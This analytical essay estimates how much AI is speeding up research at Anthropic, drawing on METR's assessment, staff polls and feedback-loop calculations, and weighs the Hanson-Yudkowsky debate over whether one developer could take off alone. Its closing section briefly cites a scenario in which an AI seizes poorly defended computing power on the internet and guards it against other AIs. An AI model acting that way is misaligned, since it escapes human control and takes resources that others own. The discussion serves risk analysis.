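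Ruling out training compute still leaves the computation that Anthropic spends on experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more of it, since extra ideas are worth little if nobody can test them. He uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

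labour<sup>0.55</sup> × (research compute)<sup>0.45</sup>

With compute unchanged, labour would have to increase more than sixfold to make software progress 2.8 times as fast. If compute rises in step with labour, each needs to increase only 2.8-fold. Labour then accounts for 55 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale, which reduces METR's 80 per cent to 44 per cent. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share falls below half.

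The argument relies on Anthropic's incentive to buy chips, which is weaker evidence than a record of purchases. For extra compute to explain the speed-up, research compute would also have to have grown faster than it did before October 2025, because its earlier growth already contributed to the earlier pace. Still, the argument matters for the software feedback loop, which assumes a fixed stock of chips. One could reasonably credit AI with the whole speed-up if it made researchers more productive and Anthropic therefore bought more chips, but a speed-up that needed more chips is poor evidence of what would happen without them.

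Anthropic's employees believe AI has much more than doubled their own productivity. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model reported being on average around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. On Greenblatt's equation, either figure would be about enough, or more than enough, to explain the acceleration without any extra compute.

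METR nevertheless treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a person who finishes tasks faster does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had objected to the company's use of a staff survey because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

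Counts of code don't rely on self-assessment, but they measure quantity rather than quality. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out what the figure would imply if each line were still as good and as concise as before. On that assumption, every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and only Claude checked his mathematics. The assumption that code stayed as good and as concise seems the most doubtful, because engineers have less reason to keep code short when they no longer type it themselves.

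This evidence makes a negligible contribution from AI unlikely, but it does not establish METR's figure of 80 per cent. METR found a large acceleration, ruled out the most obvious alternative cause, and heard staff accounts consistent with its findings. Determining whether AI's share is nearer 40 or 80 per cent would largely require data on research compute, which Anthropic has not published.

### What Anthropic had reported itself

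Anthropic's public estimates of how much AI speeds up its research rose over the autumn. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in its August 2026 risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI. It had become less confident of this because models were scoring too near the top of its most concrete tests for the tests to measure further improvement. According to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document that accompanies the model's release, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in September, and the later card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7.

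The August statement compares research with AI to the same research without it, while the later estimates compare the current pace of model improvement with an earlier pace. AI was already helping researchers somewhat in the earlier period, so if the pace has doubled since then, the pace with AI could be somewhat more than double what it would be without it.

METR also reviewed the August report, in both its public and private versions. It found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold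 for automated research. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further in a comment quoted by thezvi, saying that Anthropic had probably already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

The difference between the 1.7 in the Haiku card and METR's 1.9 comes from recent internal models. METR's report calls three of them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Thezvi concedes that, based on released models alone, one can argue that capabilities jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise improved at their old rate. A one-time speed-up might well produce such a jump. The case that the pace has stayed higher since then therefore depends heavily on a few models that outsiders cannot test.

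The public record for the whole industry shows less change. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its figures show a rise of 17 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, which is slightly above the trend but far from double. The acceleration may be mostly in unreleased models, or Anthropic may have sped up by catching up with the leaders. Catching up would raise Anthropic's own rate of improvement without raising the industry's best score, and would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers are included.

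Anthropic uses its R&D Automation Index, described in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, to estimate how much of its AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The estimated share rose from below 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic's own models make the ratings, so the measure could drift as those models change. The index also counts work that AI leads regardless of how much it contributes to the next model. If AI leads mostly the easier tasks, the work left to humans can still limit the pace of research.

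Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much. He read METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, increasing the risks that worried METR. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its safety policy.

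The redactions also make the economic question harder to answer. METR had access to data on efficiency, staff, compute and spending on agents. Economists need much the same data to calculate whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself, but they have had to use rough public figures.

### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues made such a calculation in September 2026, seven weeks before METR's assessment. Two of the nine authors, including the lead, work at METR. Measuring capability in ECI points turns their three-part condition for self-sustaining acceleration into a minimum amount of extra research for each point.

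They took the return to research, *r*, as 1, and took capability to rise by 6.5 ECI points per unit of the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, or about 4.5 points per doubling. The condition then holds only if research effort grows by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, with each additional ECI point.

Doubling efficiency makes a model 4.5 points better. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to double research effort, which then doubles efficiency again. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that research effort has at most quadrupled over the 16 points of progress since coding agents appeared. That is at most one doubling about every 8 points, or about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, 8 points of progress lead to enough extra research for another 4.5 points, those lead to about 2.5 more, and the gains keep shrinking towards zero, much as in Chalmers's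 example.

A simple calculation supports the figure of 6.5 points per logarithmic unit of effective compute. Training compute grows 4.2-fold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows about 12.6-fold. This implies a gain of about 16 points a year, which is close to Epoch AI's trend. By this calculation, better algorithms account for about 7 of those points and more computation accounts for the rest.

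The return to research is much less certain. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, as Ho estimated in 2026, *r* is about 2.1 and research effort needs to double every 9.4 points. The observed doubling every 8 points would then be fast enough, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. If efficiency rises only 1.5-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated for small models, effort has to double every 1.7 points, and the loop is far from the threshold. Part of Ho's tenfold gain may have come from larger training runs, which a loop with fixed chips would not have. But the calculation offers little reassurance, because the range of published estimates allows either result.

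The fourfold increase is also uncertain, because it comes from reports about engineers, and coding is only part of research. Cunningham and colleagues also found no data on how much computation developers use to run AI for their own research. The data they would most like companies to publish include a breakdown of research spending and the share of technical advances that AI produces.

An average over 16 points could also hide a trend. Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that AI has recently started adding more to research per point than it did at first, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The elasticity could rise sharply if AI replaced researchers instead of assisting them, because human working hours would no longer limit research effort.

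The Slack polls allow a rough test of whether the effect per point is growing. Reported productivity doubled in a few months, from about sixfold to twelvefold. If Anthropic's models had been following Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year and then sped up 1.9-fold, they would now gain a little over 2 points a month. A doubling over three or four months would then take some 7 to 9 points. That matches the earlier rate of one doubling every 8 points, whereas the calibration requires one every 4.5. The inputs are too poor for this result to carry much weight, but the polls do not show the effect per point growing.

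METR's assessment measured how fast capabilities rose at a company that was also adding staff and chips, whereas self-sustaining acceleration is about what happens when those stay fixed. The assessment therefore does not replace any of the three quantities in the condition. The doubling is compatible with a loop strength of about 0.6, which is roughly what the calibration gives, but also with a strength above 1. The assessment does provide better evidence that AI's help to researchers shows up in finished models. Until November, one could still suspect that most of the reported uplift was lost before the next training run.

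### Naam's objection

The technology writer Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is much more sceptical than Cunningham and colleagues. He thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with about 1.8 times on the calibration above. Naam expects AI to keep improving very quickly compared with almost any other technology, but he sees no sign of runaway acceleration in the data. He argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that developers may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

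That last argument follows from the growth equation. As ideas get harder to find, AI can add a great deal to research while the pace of progress stays constant. A constant trend in the ECI is therefore consistent both with AI that contributes nothing and with AI that contributes just enough to offset the rising difficulty. An increase in the pace understates the contribution of AI and any other new inputs, because they have to offset the rising difficulty before progress can speed up.

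Naam's gap of 5 to 10 times implies that AI has had only a small effect so far. If the rest of the calibration is right, research effort would have grown only about 1.3- to 1.6-fold over the 16 points, instead of fourfold. When Naam published his essay on 27 September, there was little public evidence against this. METR's main estimate now makes such a small effect hard to defend for Anthropic. If software progress there became 2.8 times as fast and AI caused most of the speedup, a 1.6-fold increase in effort is too small to explain it. Naam's figure is still easily consistent with the low end of METR's range, a 1.2-fold speedup in software progress.

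Naam acknowledged that he could be wrong and pointed out that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress. The assessment surprised some people much closer to the subject. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### The next twelve months

METR looked for anything that might soon stop the acceleration at Anthropic. It found no evidence that a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. METR is not confident in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

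This is evidence against the view that a shortage of experimental compute is already holding Anthropic back. It is weaker evidence about a pure software loop, in which the supply of chips is fixed. Anthropic can expect to have more chips in a year, so it may not run into a limit that would stop a company with a fixed supply. The newsletter writer Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers METR's central finding significant despite its limits, but says it is unclear how far the finding applies to more complex work outside the benchmarks.

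Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to hand over than the first quarter of tasks were. The work on research judgement gives some reason to doubt that, since people tend to delegate the tasks that are easiest to specify and check.

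On 28 September 2026 more than 20 researchers published a more cautious warning. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. The warning is worth taking seriously because Pachocki and Clark work at companies with data that outsiders lack, though they also have an interest in how the public sees their technology. A months-long project would include many of the decisions about what to try next that people still make. If AI could carry one out alone, researchers could measure how much each new model adds to research without asking their colleagues how productive they feel.

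## Whether one developer could pull far ahead

A company whose research speeds up pulls ahead only if its rivals don't speed up as much. Hanson has argued since 2008 that because innovations spread, a local takeoff is very unlikely, even if AI progress as a whole becomes extremely fast.

### Hanson's case that the gains spread

In "Friendliness Factors", another post in Hanson and Yudkowsky's collection, Hanson asked what determines how far the best of several competing firms gets ahead of the others. The gap widens if firms start with unequal resources, if one win makes the next easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows if firms buy inputs from one another, or if information leaks and shared standards let competitors use it. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added several more. He gave particular weight to how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to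 its own work.

Hanson noted that the gap between leaders and the rest has varied widely in the past. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, whereas the gains from farming and industry were spread much more evenly. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily by then.

He gave a fuller version of the argument in 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He doubted that a single project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could, within weeks, turn a system that usually loses to one person with ordinary tools into one that can take over the world. To grow faster than the rest of the world, the project would have to innovate faster, and the rest of the world is already trying hard to innovate. A feedback loop in which better software helps write better software gives the project little advantage if its rivals have a similar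 loop. If the project kept its improvements secret, others couldn't build on them, but it would also lose revenue it needs to grow.

Hanson also thinks that no single discovery could make a project so much better. In his view, intelligence is the ability to do many different mental tasks, which a mind does by combining a large number of modules, each full of accumulated detail. He calls this detail content, and he calls the overall design that holds the modules together architecture. A system that was better at innovation in general would need better versions of thousands of modules, and he thinks this would take far more innovation than a project the size of the Manhattan Project could produce. In nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices.

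In *Is The City-ularity Near?*, Hanson compared minds to cities. He made fun of the idea that a brilliant theory of cities could let its inventors build a city so attractive that everyone moves there, and then use the profits to conquer the world. Cities work well because people got many details right, so they improve gradually, and no city suddenly becomes far better than the rest. Value can still become very concentrated. Hanson cited an estimate that the land in and around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002. Assuming, as he did, that land makes up a third of the value of real estate, the area had about 27 per cent of the value of all real estate in developed countries (he wrote "over 30%"), but New York never came close to outgrowing the rest of the world.

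*How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) makes a similar comparison with firms. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end with a few giant firms that ran everything. According to Hanson, most scholars today don't think even unregulated firms would grow so large. A firm gains from making something itself when the work needs tight coordination with its main activities, or when a contract with an outside supplier would be hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient.

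These comparisons are weaker for AI than they look. A developer with spare chips can double its AI researchers by loading the same file onto more machines, whereas nobody can copy New York, and a firm has to find and train its skilled employees. The copies also have the same knowledge and presumably much the same aims, so some of the coordination problems that limit the size of firms may be milder. Hanson's comparison with firms is more convincing for things a developer has to buy from others, such as chips and electricity.

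### Large and small innovations

About a decade after the debate, Hanson wrote in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?* that the main reason he could see to expect a local takeoff was that AI progress might be unusually "lumpy", or arrive in a few large pieces. A team that found one could jump far ahead. But research on innovation generally finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements.

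Hanson proposed using citations to check whether AI is different from other fields. When a paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year, the distribution looks much the same in most fields. If AI progress were unusually lumpy, a few AI papers should get an unusually large share of the citations. Hanson expected that they would not, and he said in 2019 that academic progress was not lumpy by this measure in any field, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. However, he conceded that citations might reflect how a paper ranks within its field instead of how large an advance it made, in which case every field would look alike. A bigger problem with using citations to judge whether one developer could pull far ahead is that they leave out discoveries that companies keep secret.

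By 2023, Hanson was listing secrecy as a separate condition. He argued in *What are reasonable AI fears?* that very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that stay secret within one project for a long time are each quite rare. If each had a probability of one in ten and they were independent, all three would occur together in one case in a thousand. One commenter replied that the first two are probably correlated, because an ability to improve oneself would also lead to fast progress. If the first two always occurred together, the probability of all three would rise to one in a hundred.

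The history of learning algorithms includes both large and small steps. The switch to the Transformer was a very large step, which brought most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated. But each record in the NanoGPT speedrun improved on the last by less than 5 per cent on average, and Hanson expects progress to come in small steps like these.

Even the Transformer did not give one developer a lasting monopoly. Google researchers published it in 2017, and OpenAI and others built their language models on it. A large discovery can therefore speed up the whole field without producing a local takeoff. A company that found something comparable today would have much stronger reasons to keep it secret, so Hanson's third condition matters more than his first.

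### Whether content holds a newcomer back

In 2017, the program AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at the game Go without studying any human games. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence that accumulated human knowledge matters little. Hanson replied that one large gain should hardly change anyone's estimate of how large gains usually are, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He had also always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without much accumulated knowledge. Go suits a program that learns by playing against itself, because the rules are fixed and both players see the whole board. DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II needed human games to get started.

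Language models depend much more on human content, since developers train them on a significant fraction of everything people have written. This supports Hanson's view that content matters, but the need for content doesn't provide the protection he expected against one developer pulling far ahead. In 2014 he compared superintelligence to industry, which a medieval blacksmith could never have built alone because it needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Training a language model puts much of the written record of such inventions into a single file within months. Any developer with enough chips can start from nearly the same public texts.

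A developer could gain a lead from content its rivals can't get, such as examples written by paid experts, records of failed experiments or the conversations of millions of customers. Knowledge that people have never written down is also hard to collect. A developer that automates its research could quickly accumulate private experimental results, and rivals would have to repeat the experiments or learn the answers another way.

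### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky's main reply on locality, "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" (December 2008), argued that improvements would stay where they were made because AI designs would differ too much. The projects he saw at conferences on general AI had incompatible architectures, and nobody could buy a standard package of knowledge that worked in any system. He thought that even two AIs with the same design would in effect write their thoughts in different languages if each formed its own concept of an apple. Improvements to source code would be just as hard to trade, because an AI could modify its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to an AI written differently. The improvements, and the "compound interest" on them, would therefore probably stay local.

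Hanson answered that new technologies start out in many different styles and then converge. As AI developers found out what worked, they would adopt similar designs, which would make sharing easier. He was right that designs would converge, since nearly all leading language models are variants of the Transformer.

But Yudkowsky's conclusion can hold even if developers use compatible designs. Suppose they all use nearly the same architecture, and one of them finds a much better learning algorithm and keeps it secret. It trains a model with the algorithm and runs as many copies as its chips allow. Every copy benefits at once and can help look for the next algorithm. Rivals could easily use the discovery if they knew about it, so the developer's lead lasts only until the secret gets out or a rival finds something equally good.

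Yudkowsky also denied that a shared takeoff would be safe for people. He expected the barriers between AIs and human brains to be far higher than those between AIs, so humans would be "like a country that no one can invest in". An AI that thinks thousands of times as fast as a person has little reason to spend what feels to it like a year explaining an idea and waiting for an answer that is probably wrong. So even if Hanson is right that many AIs would share the gains, humans might not.

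### Who predicted better

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) scores the predictions that the two made between 2008 and 2013. The table gives its verdicts.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Better prediction so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a large database of facts that people enter by hand, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before emulations of human brains? | Yes | Slightly more likely not | Yudkowsky |
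| Will AIs be able to exchange knowledge easily? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one AI project help others much? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Are algorithms much more important than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Does human content matter little if the architecture is right? | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Will simple architectures work across many domains? | Probably yes | Probably no | Unclear |

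Overall, it concludes that Hanson did a little better. His advantage is clearer on locality alone, because the two questions about sharing are central there, while Cyc and brain emulation matter little. A project that needs as much hardware as the largest training runs can hardly start with a tiny fraction of the world's resources. According to figures in the comments, the computation used in those runs grew more than 10,000-fold between 2012 and 2020, while algorithms for image recognition became 44 times as efficient. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008 could probably run a mind about as smart as a human's, and that perhaps even one from 1996 could, which would have let a small team set off a takeoff from a basement.

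Several commenters disputed the scoring. One would have given Yudkowsky the question about exchanging knowledge, because developers mostly train each new language model from scratch and can't simply transfer what an old one has learned. Others replied that averaging the weights of two models works if they share an early stage of training, and that hobbyists were already using text written by GPT-4 to pass on its abilities to versions of Meta's LLaMA. Another objected that Hanson, given his enthusiasm for Cyc, would not have expected a simple network trained on huge amounts of text to work at all. Another thought that only a few questions were already clear, and favored Yudkowsky on general architectures and the early arrival of AI, and Hanson on the importance of computing power and large investments.

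One criticism of the verdict for Hanson is that when Yudkowsky wrote about improvements to an AI's source code, he may have meant something closer to the contents of a trained network than to the Transformer or the training procedure. If so, the verdict is less secure. But Hanson's prediction about learning algorithms themselves has clearly held up, because a better algorithm has usually helped everybody who learned about it. Researchers published most of their discoveries in the years this evidence comes from, so it shows that algorithms can spread easily but not how quickly a secret one would spread.

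### How a new algorithm reaches rivals

A learning algorithm costs almost nothing to copy, which helps both the inventor and the imitator. The inventor searches once and can then use the result in every training run. If nine out of ten ideas fail and each costs the same to test, an imitator who already knows which one works can test one idea instead of ten and save 90 per cent of the cost. By contrast, a rival that learns how a better chip factory works still has to build the factory.

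Algorithms spread fastest through publication, which is how the optimiser Muon spread from the NanoGPT contest. Leading companies have good reasons not to publish ideas like this. For example, McCandlish's defence of Anthropic's redactions is persuasive only if rivals could use the redacted information.

Employees who change jobs also take knowledge with them. They may not be allowed to bring code, but they remember which approaches worked and which failed. Automation would weaken this route, because fewer people would understand each discovery if AIs did most of the research, and an AI researcher can't resign and join a competitor. But somebody could steal its weights and get both the researcher and its ideas.

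A rival can also train its own model on the answers of a better one. This may copy much of the better model's ability without showing the rival how to build such a model itself. The rival catches up with that model but gets little help in building the next one, so it can stay close without ever taking the lead. If the developer uses a new model only for its own research, rivals have no answers to train on until it releases the model or something based on it.

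As Hanson pointed out, a developer that holds a model back loses the revenue from selling it. That loss would mean fewer chips over several years, but it would matter much less over a few months, because the developer could hardly turn revenue into new chip factories that quickly. A very fast takeoff therefore weakens one of Hanson's reasons for expecting developers to share.

Unequal access to chips would give the leader an advantage even if every algorithm leaked immediately. A rival with the same software but a tenth of the chips can run only a tenth as many AI researchers and experiments. If an algorithm's benefit grows with the size of the training run, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer, the rival also gains less from each algorithm it copies, and only the few companies with the most chips can make full use of it.

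### How long leads have lasted

Leads between developers have been short. In *Foom Update* (2022), Hanson observed that the best AI systems were not much better than the second and third best, which he considered weak evidence against one system getting vastly ahead. He also conceded that architecture seemed to affect performance substantially, though perhaps no more than in earlier AI systems.

More recent data show a similar pattern. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the leading models by about four months. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index changed hands 17 times, about once every seven weeks. No developer turned an early lead into a growing one in the public rankings.

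This is good evidence that imitation and parallel discovery have kept up so far, even while AI was already writing much of the code. But the rankings compare only released models, and METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic depends heavily on unreleased ones. The gap between internal models could be larger or smaller than the public one. Suppose two companies release equally good models on the same day, but one finished its model a month earlier and the other six months earlier. The ranking would show a tie even though the second company was five months ahead.

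The four-month lag also depends partly on what the leaders choose to release. Developers of open models can test the leading models, train on their answers and read what the leaders publish. If the leaders stopped releasing their best models, the lag might grow even if open developers worked just as hard. Benchmarks can also make a follower look closer than it is, since matching a leader's scores on known tests is easier than matching its performance on unfamiliar work.

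### A four-month lag at ten times the pace

The same lag in months leaves a developer further behind when AI progress is faster, as Ord's point about rivals in a fast takeoff implies. If progress runs ten times as fast as before, a developer four months behind lacks what would have been 40 months of progress at the old pace. The table converts this gap into algorithmic efficiency, assuming that efficiency used to triple each year and that the speed-up applies to software.

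| Pace compared with the past | Past progress contained in a four-month lag | Leader's advantage in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 4 months | 1.4-fold |
| Twice as fast | 8 months | 2.1-fold |
| 5 times as fast | 20 months | 6.2-fold |
| 10 times as fast | 40 months | 39-fold |

In the last row, the leader could run 39 times as many AI researchers of a given ability as the follower on the same number of chips. If both developers speed up tenfold at the same point in their development, the follower does so four months after the leader, and the leader's advantage reaches its full size only then.

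A reasonable starting assumption is a constant lag between developers. In the growth equation, a developer's rate of progress depends on its efficiency and research effort, not on the date. Two developers with equal chips who learn nothing from each other will therefore go through the same stages a fixed number of months apart. Copying the leader shortens the lag, but a follower with fewer chips can fall further behind. If having fewer chips makes every stage take twice as long, the lag in months grows at each stage, even if both developers started at the same time.

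When research speeds up, how much a follower's lag shrinks depends on what causes the lag. If a four-month lag is all research that the follower's own AI can do ten times as fast, it falls to about 12 days. Developers now make as much progress in 12 days as they used to make in four months, so the gap in capability stays the same. But if three of the four months are a training run that nobody can shorten, the lag falls only to 3.1 months, and the gap in capability grows to 31 months of progress at the old pace. Davidson expects developers to use some of their software gains to shorten training runs, which would help followers as well as leaders.

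The lag would also shorten if leading developers kept releasing their best models, if laws required them to disclose their methods, or if different teams kept finding the same ideas independently. Tighter secrecy, long internal use before release, and agreements that reserve new chips for one company would lengthen it.

### From a large lead to a local takeoff

A local takeoff requires one developer to gain a large enough lead to outweigh everyone else's resources. Effective compute, which counts both chips and algorithms, is a rough way to compare them. A developer with 10 per cent of the world's AI chips has a ninth as many as everyone else combined, so its algorithms have to be more than nine times as efficient for it to exceed their total. If all the others are exactly four months behind, algorithms have to become more than nine times as efficient in those four months.

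| Leader's share of the world's AI chips | Efficiency advantage needed | Pace at which a four-month lag provides it |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3-fold | 3 times the past pace |
| 10% | 9-fold | 6 times |
| 5% | 19-fold | 8 times |
| 1% | 99-fold | 12.5 times |

These speeds are high, but most are no higher than those in Forethought's simulations of a software explosion. The assumption that everyone else is four months behind is more doubtful. Suppose the leader has 10 per cent of the chips, progress is six times as fast as in the past, and one rival with another 10 per cent is a month behind. The leader then has only about two-thirds as much effective compute as everyone else combined. Since the public lead has changed hands every seven weeks, a close rival seems more realistic than a four-month lead over everyone.

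A project would also need more than effective compute to dominate. An AI whose software is 39 times as efficient still needs experiments, factories and people to act on its ideas, and it may have to buy its chips from the same suppliers as its competitors. This interdependence, which is on Hanson's list, would limit a leader that wanted to build things much more than one that could do most of its damage or make most of its money with software.

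The lead might also be temporary. If software progress slows near a ceiling, as it does in a typical run of Forethought's simulation, a follower reaches nearly the same level a few months later. For the lead to last, the leader would have to use it to gain something its rivals couldn't take away.

Hanson's list includes such a case under the heading "Grab It First". If taking and defending a resource costs much less than it is worth, whoever takes it first gains a further advantage. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that takes over all the poorly defended computing power on the internet and then defends it against other AIs. A company might also sign long contracts for most of the future chip supply, or persuade a government to restrict its competitors. A leader with a few months' advantage could try any of these, but rivals, suppliers and governments could see its products improving and act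 before it finished, unless it had kept those products secret.
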